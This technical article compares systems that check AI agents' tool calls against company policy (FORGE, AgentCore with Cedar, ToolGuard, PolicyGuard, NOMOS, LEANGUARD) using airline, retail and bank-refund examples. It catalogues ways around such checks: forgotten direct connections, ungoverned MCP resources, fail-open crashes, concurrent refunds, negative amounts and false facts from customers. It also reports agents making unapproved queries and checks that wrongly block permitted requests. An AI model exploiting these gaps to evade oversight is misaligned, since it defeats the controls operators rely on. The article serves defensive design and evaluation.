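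Rejecting a call adds more delay than checking it, because the model has to read the error and try again. In another test, FORGE required a team of drug-safety agents to get approval before querying a government database. The agents made 40 unapproved queries over 15 runs without this enforcement and none with it, but the blocked attempts and retries helped raise the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds.

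### Routes around the check

If a developer connects the agent directly to the refund service to fix an urgent problem and forgets to remove the connection, the agent can issue refunds that are never checked against any rule.

Some gaps are part of a product's design. AgentCore's gateway uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside systems. Besides tools, MCP covers "resources" (data an agent can read) and "prompts" (ready-made instructions). According to AWS, policy rules apply only to tools, and the gateway always allows resources and prompts. If a bank offered account statements as resources, it could not use policy rules to control who read them.

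FORGE intercepts each call when the agent's software passes it to a tool. It also intercepts web requests made through two common programming libraries, in case a tool's code contacts an outside service directly. It can't detect lower-level network connections that bypass both checks.

The bank can make a forgotten route harmless by never giving the agent credentials for the refund service. The gateway would hold them and attach them only to calls that pass its check, and the refund service would reject requests without them. Both products support something like this. An AgentCore interceptor can replace the credentials on a request, and FORGE's server can add them to a web request.

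### Wrong facts and untrusted arguments

In FORGE's airline tests, the agent needed the customer's confirmation before changing a booking, but the rule accepted a confirmation from anywhere in the relevant conversation history, even if it was old or about a different booking. A customer who said yes to changing one flight could therefore satisfy the check for cancelling another. The retail rules were stricter in that they accepted an earlier yes only if it matched the order and what the agent had proposed.

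Arguments are a bigger risk, because the model writes them. An example rule in AWS's post on Cedar forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The rule takes that date from the tool call, so AWS's claim that the engine will deny any such refund is true only if the model enters the right date. If a customer says she placed a four-month-old order last week, and the model enters last week's date, the refund passes.

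AWS distinguishes between the two sources in another example, where a customer's membership tier comes from her login token, which the model can't change, and the order quantity comes from the tool call. A rule can restrict an argument to a permitted range, but a value within that range can still be false. In the safer design, the model supplies only the order number, and the check looks up the date and confirms that the order belongs to this customer.

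Amounts need a lower limit too. The bank's Cedar rule permits anything up to $100, which includes a refund of −$50. If the refund tool accepted negative amounts and they reduced the month's total, the agent could then issue a refund that the limit on that total should have stopped. A second condition requiring the amount to be above zero prevents this.

### Two refunds at once

Suppose a customer with no earlier refunds has the bank's chat open on her phone and her laptop, and asks for $60 on each. The timing could work out like this:

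1. The check for the first request reads the ledger and finds $0.
2. The check for the second request reads the ledger and also finds $0.
3. Both checks work out 0 + 60 = 60 and allow the refund.
4. The bank pays out $120.

The rule is right, and each check read the ledger correctly. The problem arises because the other request can change the ledger between the check and the payment.

One agent can cause this without a second device, because a model can output several tool calls in one turn. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests, about 34% of airline turns and 20% of retail turns that contained tool calls had more than one. Under both companies' policies, the agent was supposed to make one call at a time, but FORGE didn't enforce that rule.

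AgentCore handles no more than one authorization at a time within a session, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub. That helps with two calls in one chat, but not when a customer uses a phone and a laptop, which would normally have separate sessions. Even within one session, a refund cap can go wrong depending on whether it adds up requests or responses. AWS's history records a request when the engine authorizes it and a response shortly after the tool finishes, so a cap based on responses can miss a refund that is still in progress. Adding up requests includes that refund, but also includes refunds that the tool then failed to pay, so the cap could block refunds that should be allowed.

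FORGE has a related weakness. If a function starts several tasks internally and FORGE isn't connected to each of them, a check may run on an incomplete record of events.

Databases have long solved this with locks. The refund function can lock the customer's record, read the month's total, compare it with the limit, issue the refund and only then release the lock. The second request has to wait, and by the time it runs, the $60 is in the ledger. This is a good reason to have the refund tool enforce the limit itself even when a separate check runs first, because the tool can test the limit and record the payment in one step. If the bank can't change the tool, its check could reserve the $60 before allowing the call and release it if the payment fails.

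### When the check itself crashes

A check returns no decision if it can't reach the ledger or if it crashes on an unexpected input. The check fails open if the software then lets the call through, and fails closed if the software refuses it. Reddy and colleagues' experimental checks failed open.

AgentCore denies every tool call, including those that the rules permit, if its gateway lacks permission to access the policy engine, according to AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions*. A request without a session ID also fails if the engine contains a temporal rule.

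Failing closed is the sensible choice for refunds. A customer who has to wait an hour for $35 is barely harmed, while a check that fails open gives people a reason to make it crash. Someone who found that a strangely formatted amount crashed the check could use that format to get around the limit whenever they liked.

The opposite holds for the bank's rule on fraud. If the tool that transfers a conversation to a person sits behind the same gateway, a fault in the policy engine would leave a customer whose card was stolen with an agent that can't transfer her. The bank could let that one tool run without a decision from the policy engine, or give customers a way to reach a person that doesn't depend on the gateway.

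The model also needs error messages that distinguish a denial by the policy engine from an internal fault. AWS's *Errors* lists separate codes for the two. If the bank's software turned both into the same message, the agent might tell a customer that she had used up her refunds when the service was only briefly down.

A check can also be off without anyone realising. AgentCore has a trial mode, called LOG_ONLY in AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, in which the engine evaluates each call and records its verdict but blocks nothing. The bank could use it to look for false blocks before the rules affect customers. If nobody turns on enforcement afterwards, the refund limit is still only an instruction in the prompt. AWS's permissions guide warns that a missing permission can make the engine fail silently in this mode, and that the fault appears only once enforcement is on. An empty list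 of denials might therefore mean that the agent made no forbidden calls or that the engine never evaluated any. The bank can find out by requesting a $140 refund on a test account and checking that the engine records a denial.

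## What action checks change in controlled tests

The bank can confirm with a single test call that its check rejects a $140 refund. To find out whether the check improves the service, the bank has to run the same agent on the same requests with and without the check. A check that stops every forbidden action can still make the service worse if it also rejects permitted requests or leaves the agent unable to continue.

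On the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, Reddy and colleagues compared a prompt alone with a prompt backed by checks. The agent had the airline's policy in its prompt in both cases.

### Four checks on 50 airline tasks

The team wrote four deterministic checks as short Python functions:

- The cancellation check rejects a cancellation unless the fare, the time since booking, the insurance and any flights already taken make the reservation eligible.
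- The baggage check rejects updates that misprice free bags or remove bags.
- The passenger check rejects any change to the number of passengers.
- The read-first check rejects a change to a record that the agent has not looked up in the current session.

The small model gpt-4o-mini attempted each of the 50 tasks five times without the checks and five times with them. It succeeded in 74 of 250 conversations without the checks (29.6%) and 105 of 250 with them (42.0%), a gain of 12.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). Fifteen further attempts at each task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks completed in all five attempts (pass^5) rose more, from 8.0% (4 tasks) to 26.0% (13 tasks).

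In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong even though no tool had returned an error. These failures may not all be policy violations, so 78% is an upper limit on the share that action checks could prevent. Four checks recovered a much smaller share.

The larger model, gpt-5.2, went from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same checks. This result is weaker evidence because the team did not repeat the experiment and the confidence interval for the gain starts at only 0.4 points.

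### Where the gain came from

At least one check rejected a call on 26 of the 50 tasks. Success on those tasks rose by 19.2 points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose by 5.0 points, from 46.7% to 51.7%. Weighting each gain by its share of the tasks gives the overall figure:

0.52 × 19.2 + 0.48 × 5.0 ≈ 12.4.

The 5.0-point gain is almost certainly due to chance, because a check that allows every call has no effect on the conversation. The gain's confidence interval, −5.0 to 14.2, also includes zero. The first term alone, about 10 points, is probably a better estimate of the checks' effect, though chance may have affected it too.

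The pattern for gpt-5.2 was similar. Its success rate doubled from 33.3% to 66.7% on the 18 tasks where a check rejected an action and fell slightly, from 76.9% to 74.4%, on the rest.

The size of the gain therefore depends on how often customers' requests lead the agent into a forbidden action. The gain was 30 points on eight tasks that the researchers chose because they produced many such violations. A bank whose customers rarely request refunds above the limit would see hardly any change in its agent's success rate.

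### How often each check was right

Reddy and colleagues compared each rejected call with the task's reference solution. They counted the rejection as correct if the solution also avoided the call, and as a false block if the solution made it. They also removed the checks one at a time to see how success changed. The audit included a fifth check, on changes to basic-economy tickets, which they left out of the main test.

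| Check | Rejections | Correct | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | −2 |
| Read first | 90 | 70 | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | +4 |

The baggage check was wrong in 40 of its 42 rejections. About one in five rejections by the four checks in the main test was wrong.

The researchers credit the cancellation check with nearly all of the gain. That is plausible given how often it rejected calls and how accurate it was, but the results from removing individual checks are weak support. Removing the passenger check raised success by 4 points, which is hard to explain because that check rejected only nine calls, all correctly. If that rise is noise, the 2-point fall from removing the cancellation check may be noise as well.

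*Think Before You Act* (2026) also reports false blocks, from code checks for the same airline. The checks at first flagged 11.3% of correct write calls. After one round of corrections based on logged calls, they flagged 1.4% of correct write calls on tasks that weren't used for the corrections.

### A customer who states false facts

In one of the airline tasks, the customer gives a false time to make a forbidden cancellation look allowed. Agents with the checks handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts, across gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1. Without the checks, they handled it correctly in at most one in 16. The check reads the reservation in the database, so the customer's story doesn't affect the result.

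### When the tools already enforce the rules

Reddy and colleagues also tested checks on eight retail tasks, where the tools themselves already enforce many of the rules. Successful conversations fell from 40 of 64 without the checks to 37 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the fall came from a bug that made the checks block corrected calls the tools would have accepted.

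However, a tool may enforce only some of a company's rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran a small open model on all 114 retail tasks and counted violations directly, using a separate set of hand-written rules. With checks, the share of the model's write calls that broke a rule fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Most of the rejected calls would have changed an order before the customer had confirmed, and the tools do not test for confirmation.

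With action checks, the benchmark's success rate fell only slightly, from 52.4% to 50.2%, because its scoring doesn't detect a missing confirmation. Among the conversations scored as successes, 52 of 239 contained a violation without checks, compared with 11 of 229 with them.

These figures depend on how one reads the policy. Yu and colleagues required a new confirmation for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the violation rate falls from 13.6% to 5.3% instead.

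### Code checks for a whole policy

The code checks that ToolGuard generates from a written policy did much worse than the four hand-written checks. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang and colleagues compared ToolGuard with no check and with PolicyGuard, their own model-judged check. The agent, GPT-5.4, attempted each of the airline's 24 refusal tasks and 26 permitted changes four times.

| Check | All tasks, pass^1 | Refusals, pass^1 | Permitted changes, pass^1 | All tasks, pass^4 |
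|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 86.5% | 43.3% | 46.0% |
| ToolGuard | 57.5% | 96.9% | 21.2% | 52.0% |
| PolicyGuard | 71.0% | 100.0% | 44.2% | 58.0% |

ToolGuard improved refusals by 10.4 points and cut success on permitted changes by 22.1 points, or about half. Weighted by the number of tasks, that comes to

0.48 × 10.4 − 0.52 × 22.1 ≈ −6.5.

Even so, the agent's pass^4 rose because it refused correctly in all four attempts on more tasks. The number of permitted changes it completed in all four attempts stayed at five of 26, since it lost successes only on changes it had previously completed in some attempts but not all.

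In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang and colleagues report that ToolGuard lowered the other two agents' success at a single attempt, from 81.5% to 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 70.0% to 51.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both agents' pass^4 scores also fell. Kang's team was testing a competitor to its own system, but it used ToolGuard's published code.

### Why the two airline results differ

Both experiments used code to check calls to the same airline's tools, but their single-attempt results were opposite, probably in part because they enforced different rules. Reddy and colleagues picked a few rules that a program can check against the airline's records, and they chose the final set after trying candidates on these same tasks. ToolGuard was meant to cover the policy for every write tool. It blocked 74% of GPT-5.4's write calls, 79% of Sonnet's and 71% of Gemini's.

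The agents also performed differently without checks. gpt-4o-mini failed most tasks, so a check had many failures to fix. GPT-5.4 already refused correctly 86.5% of the time, so a check could add at most 13.5 percentage points on refusals and could disrupt many permitted changes. The difference in starting performance can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-5.2 was also fairly strong and still gained from the hand-written checks.

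A third possibility is that ToolGuard's checks lacked information. They looked up customer and reservation records but, according to the *POLICYGUARD* paper, received no conversation history. Without that history, a check cannot determine whether the customer said yes, so it has to block some valid bookings or let some invalid ones through. The same team's later paper describes ToolGuard as able to use conversation history, so the problem may lie in the checks tested rather than in ToolGuard's design.

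Code checks that cover many rules do not have to lower success. Success on airline tasks rose with FORGE, whose rules could look for a customer's confirmation. It also rose in Yu and colleagues' airline test, from 39.2% to 47.6%, though the gain is significant only when success means passing two, three or four attempts in a row. Their checks record what the customer has said as well as what the tools return. Violations fell from 66.3% of write calls to 2.6%. The agent also made fewer write calls, 116 instead of 353, mainly because the checks refused so many.

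None of these experiments isolates the cause. Running ToolGuard with only its cancellation rules on Kang's agents would show how much of the damage came from the other rules.

Reddy and colleagues also did not report results for refusals and permitted changes separately, so their overall gain could include losses on permitted changes. On at least three tasks, gpt-5.2 did worse after a check rejected an action.

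### PolicyGuard, a check that reads the conversation

PolicyGuard gives the decision to a second language model. When the agent requests a booking, the process goes like this:

1. The software holds the booking call before it reaches the tool.
2. It sends the second model the call, the full policy, a checklist for the booking tool and the conversation so far, including tool results.
3. The model marks each item on the checklist as met or not met. Items include "offer insurance" and "get an explicit yes after listing the details".
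4. It then passes or blocks the call. A block comes with one to three sentences telling the agent what is missing and what to do next.

Calls that only read data skip the check. The checker, a second model, is instructed to trust only values confirmed by tool results, whatever the customer claims. In the main tests, the same model served as both agent and checker, so that a strong checker could not make up for a weak agent.

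Kang and colleagues give a short mathematical argument for including the conversation. Let *A* be the call, *H* the history before it and *p*(*H*, *A*) the probability that the call complies with the policy. A check that sees only *A* estimates this probability, and its score is the average squared error. The lowest error it can achieve is

E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + E[Var(*p* | *A*)].

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second is the extra error from not seeing that history. Suppose half of all identical booking calls follow a clear yes, the other half don't, and nothing else affects *p*. With the history, *p* is always 0 or 1, so the first term is zero. Without it, the best estimate for every call is one half, and the error is 0.25. More computing power wouldn't reduce this error, because the calls are identical.

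One experiment used a version of PolicyGuard without the checklist and removed the messages between customer and agent from its input. GPT-5.4's success on permitted changes fell from 26% to zero in 104 conversations. Without those messages, the checker could not confirm that the customer had agreed to anything.

The next table compares how many write calls the two systems blocked.

| Agent | Blocked on refusal tasks, ToolGuard | Blocked on refusal tasks, PolicyGuard | All writes blocked, ToolGuard | All writes blocked, PolicyGuard |
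|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 14 | 73.9% | 44.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 78.5% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 16 | 18 of 19 | 71.1% | 57.8% |

Kang and colleagues measure recall, the proportion of violations that a check catches, as the share of calls blocked on refusal tasks. This measure is rough because they labelled calls by type of task instead of judging each one, so a harmless call on a refusal task counts as a violation and a premature booking on a permitted-change task counts as valid. It also rests on very few calls, since the agents usually refused without attempting a write. Only Gemini's figures show a clear difference in recall, 95% against 31%.

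On whole tasks, PolicyGuard raised pass^4 by 12 points for GPT-5.4, 6 for Sonnet and 12 for Gemini. All three agents handled all 24 refusal tasks correctly in every attempt, but they showed no statistically clear improvement on permitted changes. With GPT-5.4, pass^4 rose by less than a point on both the retail and telecoms tasks.

### PolicyGuard's mistakes and costs

On refusal tasks, PolicyGuard let through two write calls, both invalid. In one, the checker accepted Sonnet's claim that a gift card with $200 on it would cover a $192 fare difference. In the other, Gemini tried to book a flight on a date when that flight didn't exist. The airline's tools rejected both, so neither did any harm, but a more permissive payment tool might have accepted the first.

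PolicyGuard also blocked valid requests. One of Gemini's customers wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the checker rejected the call because the reply wasn't simply "yes". Gemini completed that task in all four attempts without PolicyGuard, but only once with it. In another task, the checker required the agent to offer insurance again, with the price, to a customer who had already declined it. Successful attempts at that task fell from four to two.

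Code checks can also block actions that the policy allows. Yu and colleagues found that a rule against modifying basic-economy flights stopped customers from upgrading their cabin while keeping the same flights.

PolicyGuard added an average of 13 seconds per conversation for GPT-5.4, 19 for Sonnet and 45 for Gemini. It also added around one or two cents in model fees per conversation. A smaller checking model cut GPT-5.4's median wait for a passed check from 7.9 to 2.6 seconds, but pass^4 fell from 58% to 52%.

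Yu and colleagues built a PolicyGuard-style checker and compared it with their code checks. Success at a single attempt was about the same, 47.2% for the checker and 47.6% for the code checks, but conversations with the checker took 74% longer. When they used a local model as the checker, pass^5 dropped to 16%, compared with 32% for the code checks.

These results favour enforcing a rule like the refund limit in code. A rule that depends on what the customer agreed to is better suited to a model, or to code that has a reliable record of the agreement.

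### What happens after a rejection

Blocking a forbidden call doesn't complete the customer's request. On one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent repeatedly got the same rejection and failed all five attempts. Their checks always gave a reason for blocking a call, so their results can't separate the effect of the block from the effect of the explanation.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested the explanation separately. Five models of different sizes attempted all the airline, retail and telecoms tasks under three conditions:

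- Without checks, they succeeded on 72.7% of tasks.
- When a rejection said only that the call had not run, success fell to 68.9%.
- When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%.

The fall when rejections came without an explanation is statistically significant, but the 2-point difference between rejections with and without one is not. The agents did behave differently when given an explanation, though. Rejected calls dropped from 983 to 719, and the share of rejected actions that an agent later carried out properly, after meeting the missing condition, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. That share should never reach 100%, because many of the rejected actions were forbidden outright.

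Overall success did not improve in this test, perhaps because there was little damage to prevent. The unguarded agents made only 33 forbidden calls that changed a record, in 28 of 1,390 conversations.

A rejection also gives the agent a second chance to think, which might help even if the check is useless. *Think Before You Act* includes a placebo that flags every write call once, whether or not anything is wrong. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the content of the check mattered. On one attempt per task, the success rate was 50% both with no check and with the placebo, 57% with a model's answers alone, 68% with code checks alone and 72% with both.

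For another agent, gpt-oss-120b, it apparently didn't. Random flags raised its pass^3 from 32% to 42%, as much as the real checks did. (The system in this paper lets a call run unchecked after two rejections, so it would not count as an enforced constraint.)

### Would a stronger prompt have done as well?

Reddy and colleagues did not test whether stating the same four rules more forcefully in the prompt, or having the agent review its own decision, would have produced the same gain. This is the most important gap in their experiment, because a few extra sentences cost a company much less than new software.

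A prompt could help even when a customer gives a false booking time. The agent can read the same records as the check, so the prompt could tell it to look up the time before any cancellation and ignore what the customer says about it. The argument that prompting could not help, because the model already knows the rule and has been misled about the facts, therefore seems too strong. PolicyGuard relies on a similar instruction, given to its checking model. When simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, GPT-5.4 with PolicyGuard handled 87.5% of the refusal tasks correctly in all four attempts, compared with 75% without it.

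Another experiment by Kang and colleagues comes closest to testing prompting. Before each write call, GPT-5.4 had to review its own decision using the same policy and checklist as PolicyGuard. Its pass^4 rose from 46% to 50% with self-review, and to 58% with the separate checker. Self-review produced about a third of the separate checker's gain in this one comparison, although a different wording might have done better or worse.

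*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that had the policy in its prompt with one protected by a model trained to detect violations. The trained model reduced the attack success rate by 40–44% relative to the prompt alone and rejected fewer legitimate requests. This is evidence against relying on a prompt when users are hostile, but it provides little evidence about ordinary customers or deterministic checks.

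A fair test of prompting would apply the four checks to one group of agents and give another group the same four rules as explicit instructions to look up the relevant record first. It should also use new tasks, because Reddy and colleagues chose and tested their checks on the same 50 tasks.

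## Turning a written company policy into checks

The four hand-written airline checks helped the agent, while the larger set that ToolGuard generated from the same written policy blocked most of the agent's write calls. The effect of such checks depends a lot on how the policy's sentences are turned into conditions.

The basic difficulty, according to *MANTRA* (2026), a paper on testing whether agents follow procedural manuals, is that companies write manuals for people, in ordinary language, while an agent's behaviour is a series of tool calls. A new employee who doesn't know what the manual means by "recently" can ask a colleague, but a deterministic check needs a condition that a program can test against recorded facts.

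### Which rules a program can decide

Policies mix sentences that need very different kinds of evidence:

| Sentence in a policy | What a check would need |
|---|---|
| "Customers may cancel within 24 hours of booking." | The booking time and the current time |
| "The agent must not cancel until the customer has confirmed." | A correct reading of the conversation |
| "Staff may waive the fee in cases of exceptional hardship." | Somebody's judgement of the customer's situation |

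The 24-hour rule is decidable, meaning a program can determine from the company's records whether the rule is met. Other rules look just as precise but leave out a necessary detail. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of "no more than three transfers per hour", which could mean three by one caller or three from one account. Similarly, a cap on the amount "transferred" may or may not include transfers still in progress.

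A customer's confirmation is harder, and careful readers can disagree about whether she gave one. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 159 write calls that their own hand-written rules had already judged, in a sample weighted towards suspected violations. The two disagreed on 77 calls. The model had got the facts wrong in 30 of these, and the rules had missed a violation in three. In 43, the cause was a different reading of the policy, most often over whether one "yes" covers several changes that the agent announced together. (One case remained unresolved.)

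A company can avoid some of this by collecting the confirmation outside the chat. In LEANGUARD, a system by Sankar and colleagues, the customer confirms on a trusted screen. The software ties the confirmation to one exact action and accepts it only once, so a check can look it up like any other record.

A person has to judge whether a customer's hardship is exceptional, because no database field records it. AWS says a similar rule, to act in the customer's best financial interest, belongs in the agent's instructions and training. However, software can check that a person made the judgement. In one of AWS's examples, the engine blocks any refund above $500 unless a supervisor approved that particular charge within the last 30 minutes. Our bank could treat hardship the same way, with software checking that a member of staff has given approval.

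### From a sentence to a running check

ToolGuard, from IBM Research, automates most of the translation. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, illustrate it with a passage on cancelling flights. A customer can cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, economy passengers need travel insurance. In every case, the agent must first get an explicit confirmation. The translation goes roughly like this:

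1. **Extract the rules.** A language model splits the passage into separate rules and records which words each one came from. It then rereads the policy for rules it missed.
2. **Attach each rule to a tool.** All the rules in this passage belong to the cancellation tool.
3. **Identify the facts.** The model works out whether the call's arguments, the conversation or a lookup in the company's records can supply what each rule needs. It sets aside rules that nothing available can settle and explains why.
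4. **Write tests.** The model invents requests that comply with each rule and requests that break it. One test books economy seats for three passengers on a flight with two seats left.
5. **Generate the code.** A model writes a function for each rule, runs the tests and repairs the code until they all pass or it runs out of attempts.
6. **Review the result.** In the research version, an expert can correct the rules and examples before the code is generated, using a screen that shows which parts of the policy no rule covers yet. Langflow (2026), which makes software for building agents and now includes ToolGuard, has the user review the generated code before turning it on.

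Parts of the policy can be lost at each step. Zwerdling and colleagues compared the model's rules with a list they made by hand for the airline's 14 tools. The best model overall, GPT-4o, found 77% of the relevant passages. They also wrote 61 tests that the code generator never received. Code based on the handmade list passed 82% of them, and code based on GPT-4o's list passed 75%.

With these checks, an agent's single-attempt success rate rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and its pass^10 rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. Showing the agent the policy again before each action and prompting it to reconsider raised pass^10 only to 27.3%, which is some evidence that a stronger prompt would not have been enough.

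Zwerdling and colleagues ran only the 22 airline tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, so a check that also blocked permitted requests would have scored just as well. This may explain why their results seem to contradict those of Kang and colleagues, who found that ToolGuard lowered overall success. The 61 tests that Zwerdling and colleagues ran on the generated code did include permitted requests. The code failed those tests more often than the tests with forbidden requests, usually because of faults that stopped it from finishing.

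### Rules that permit without forbidding

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) translates the airline's policy into formulas for a solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of conditions. When the agent requests a cancellation, the software gives the solver the policy, the facts of the case and the statement "this cancellation is allowed". The software lets the request through if all of these can be true together and blocks it otherwise.

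Let *W* mean that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and *A* that the policy allows the cancellation. One translation included the rule

*W* → *A*,

or "if *W*, then *A*". For a three-day-old booking, *W* is false, so the rule places no restriction on *A*. The solver is free to make *A* true, and the cancellation goes through. A person reading the policy understands that customers can cancel *only* on the listed grounds, but the formula needs a second part to express that:

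*A* → (*W* ∨ *G*),

where ∨ means "or" and *G* means that one of the policy's other grounds applies.

Winston and colleagues needed four attempts to get a usable translation:

- A language model writing the formulas directly produced syntax errors and incomplete rules.
- Returning the solver's error messages to the model fixed the syntax, but the 50 to 60 lines it wrote left out many of the policy's conditions.
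- A commercial tool from AWS produced about 600 lines. Another language model judged that they covered around 95% of the policy, but many rules had the gap described above.
- The final version used the same tool with extra instructions, followed by manual corrections.

AWS has since added ways to refine such translations automatically (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026), so the third attempt might go better today.

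The solver reduced the share of the agent's write calls that were invalid from about half to 29%. But the agent also made slightly fewer correct write calls, and its overall success rate barely changed. These results may overstate how well the solver works, because the researchers found some of the gaps by running the benchmark they later used for the evaluation.

The solver is deterministic, but the check as a whole is not, because on every call a language model reads the conversation and fills in the facts, such as when the customer booked. If the model fills in the wrong date, the solver will apply the policy correctly to that wrong date.

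### Testing the rules before they run

Yu and colleagues' system, NOMOS, gives the language model less freedom. People first write a fixed list of conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy", with code to evaluate each one. For each sentence of the policy, the model only chooses which condition it refers to and which tools it applies to. The model does this five times, and NOMOS keeps the rules that most of the runs agree on. When it checks the rules, NOMOS takes facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by stating that the customer has approved.

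Before enforcing any rules, NOMOS uses ordinary code to check each proposed rule against the list of tools. It found structural defects in 29 of 79 proposed airline rules (37%) and 7 of 53 retail rules (13%). These counts include repeats across the five runs, so the percentages aren't shares of distinct rules. After repairs, merging and rejections, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools the agent needs for authentication. This rule would have made the agent useless. NOMOS repaired it by exempting the two lookup tools. A larger model made similar mistakes. One of its rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools because it required authentication, which the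 airline had no tool for.

A well-formed rule can also reverse the policy. The telecoms company's policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that blocked payment requests *while* a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found this error by replaying the rules over old conversations in which an agent without checks had succeeded. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in them. The same condition was correct for another tool, which restores a suspended phone line, and blocked none of the 44 calls to it.

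The bank could run a similar replay on its own chat logs if it had some confidence that the old conversations were handled properly. The replay would mostly find rules that block nearly everything. NOMOS flags a rule when it blocks at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful conversations, so a rule that wrongly blocks one customer in five would pass.

Neither test detects rules that the translation left out. In the retail tests, 40 violations still got through, and 21 of them involved two parts of the policy for which NOMOS had produced no rule. One of those parts limits where a refund can go. To find such gaps, someone has to compare the policy with the list of rules.

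### Plain language into Cedar

The AgentCore service has a similar process for Cedar, its rule language. An administrator describes a rule in ordinary English, and a language model translates it into Cedar. The software first confirms that every tool and argument in the rule exists. It then converts the rule into a mathematical formula and checks it for logical faults, which it sends back to the model to correct.

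AWS gives the example of a refund rule meant for gold or platinum customers but mistakenly written with "and" instead of "or". The rule requires a customer to be in both tiers at once, so it can never permit a refund. The analysis detects this error and also the opposite one, such as a discount rule that covers every order because it applies to orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100. AWS states that this process significantly improves accuracy but gives no figures.

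The analysis can only find faults in the logic. If the administrator types $1,000 instead of $100, the rule is still consistent and passes. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* therefore puts much of the responsibility on whoever writes the policy in English. It advises replacing "when the amount is reasonable" with an actual amount, and adding brackets to "A or B and C", which can be read two ways.

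Fewer automated checks are available for rules that depend on earlier events in a session. Cedar's analysis tools don't support Dogwood's time-based conditions, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). The software still checks that a translated rule is valid Dogwood and uses real tool names. It also returns each rule next to the sentence it came from so that somebody can compare them.

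The translator sets aside rules that the engine can't enforce. AWS gives the example of a daily limit on a customer's transfers across all her sessions. The engine also can't enforce the bank's monthly refund limit unless the bank supplies the total from its ledger.

### What a formal proof establishes

LEANGUARD offers the strongest guarantee of these systems. Sankar and colleagues write its rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A rule can permit a call, set a requirement for it or forbid it. The check allows a call exactly when

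(at least one permit applies) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid applies) ∧ (no error occurs),

where ∧ means "and". The last condition makes the check fail closed when a record is missing or malformed.

The researchers proved that their program's verdict matches this definition for every policy and every possible history of events. Testing can't show this, because it only covers the histories somebody tries. As with FORGE, the guarantee still depends on accurate facts and on every relevant call passing through the check.

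The proof also takes the formal rules as given, and people have to derive those from the company's policy. Suppose our bank's limit of "$100 in fees per customer per month" means a calendar month, and whoever translates it writes "the last 30 days". Two customers show the difference:

| Earlier refund | New request | Calendar-month total | 30-day total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 on May 20 | $35 on June 3 | $35, allow | $115, reject |
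| $80 on May 1, 9 a.m. | $35 on May 31, 3 p.m. | $115, reject | $35, allow |

The check blocks a refund that the first customer is entitled to and allows the second to be overpaid by $15. A proof would confirm that the program adds up the last 30 days correctly. Cedar's analysis would find no contradiction, and tests generated from the same misreading would all pass.

As a better test, the bank could give the person responsible for the refund policy a few dated cases like these and ask her for the right answers before she sees the rule. Cases close to a boundary, such as the end of a month or a total of exactly $100, are the most likely to show a difference between her answers and the rule's.

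Sankar and colleagues had an AI tool draft their rules and then corrected them by hand. The resulting 45 rules take up 583 lines and cover the parts of the airline, retail and telecoms policies that software can enforce on tool calls. Two rules were deliberately stricter than the policies. Those two alone caused 164 of LEANGUARD's 1,702 rejections, so about a tenth went beyond what the companies had asked for.

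LEANGUARD blocked every call that the Lean rules forbid. A language model that judged the conversations against the original policies still found violations in 5.6% of conversations, compared with 9.7% without checks. Some of the remaining violations probably involve parts of the policies that the Lean rules don't cover, and others may be the judge's mistakes.

Lean can also search for a permitted alternative to a blocked call and prove that the rules allow it. For the customer with $80 in earlier refunds, it could reduce the requested refund from $35 to $20. In tests on old rejections, 252 calls had failed because of a wrong value, and Lean found an alternative for 88 of them, typically in two milliseconds. This search isn't yet part of the running system, and the bank would still have to ask the customer whether she wants the $20.

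### Comparing the results

Since the agents, tasks and measures all differ, the published results don't show which method is best:

| System | How its makers tested the translation | Language model needed for each verdict | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolGuard | Generated tests, optional review | No | Success on 22 airline refusal tasks rose from 45.0% to 68.5% |
| Winston and colleagues' solver | Manual review and benchmark runs | Yes, to fill in the facts | Invalid airline write calls fell from about half to 29% |
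| NOMOS | Structural tests and replay | No | Violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of airline write calls |
| LEANGUARD | Manual review, plus a proof for the program that applies the rules | No | Forbidden calls that ran fell from at least 33 to none, across three businesses |

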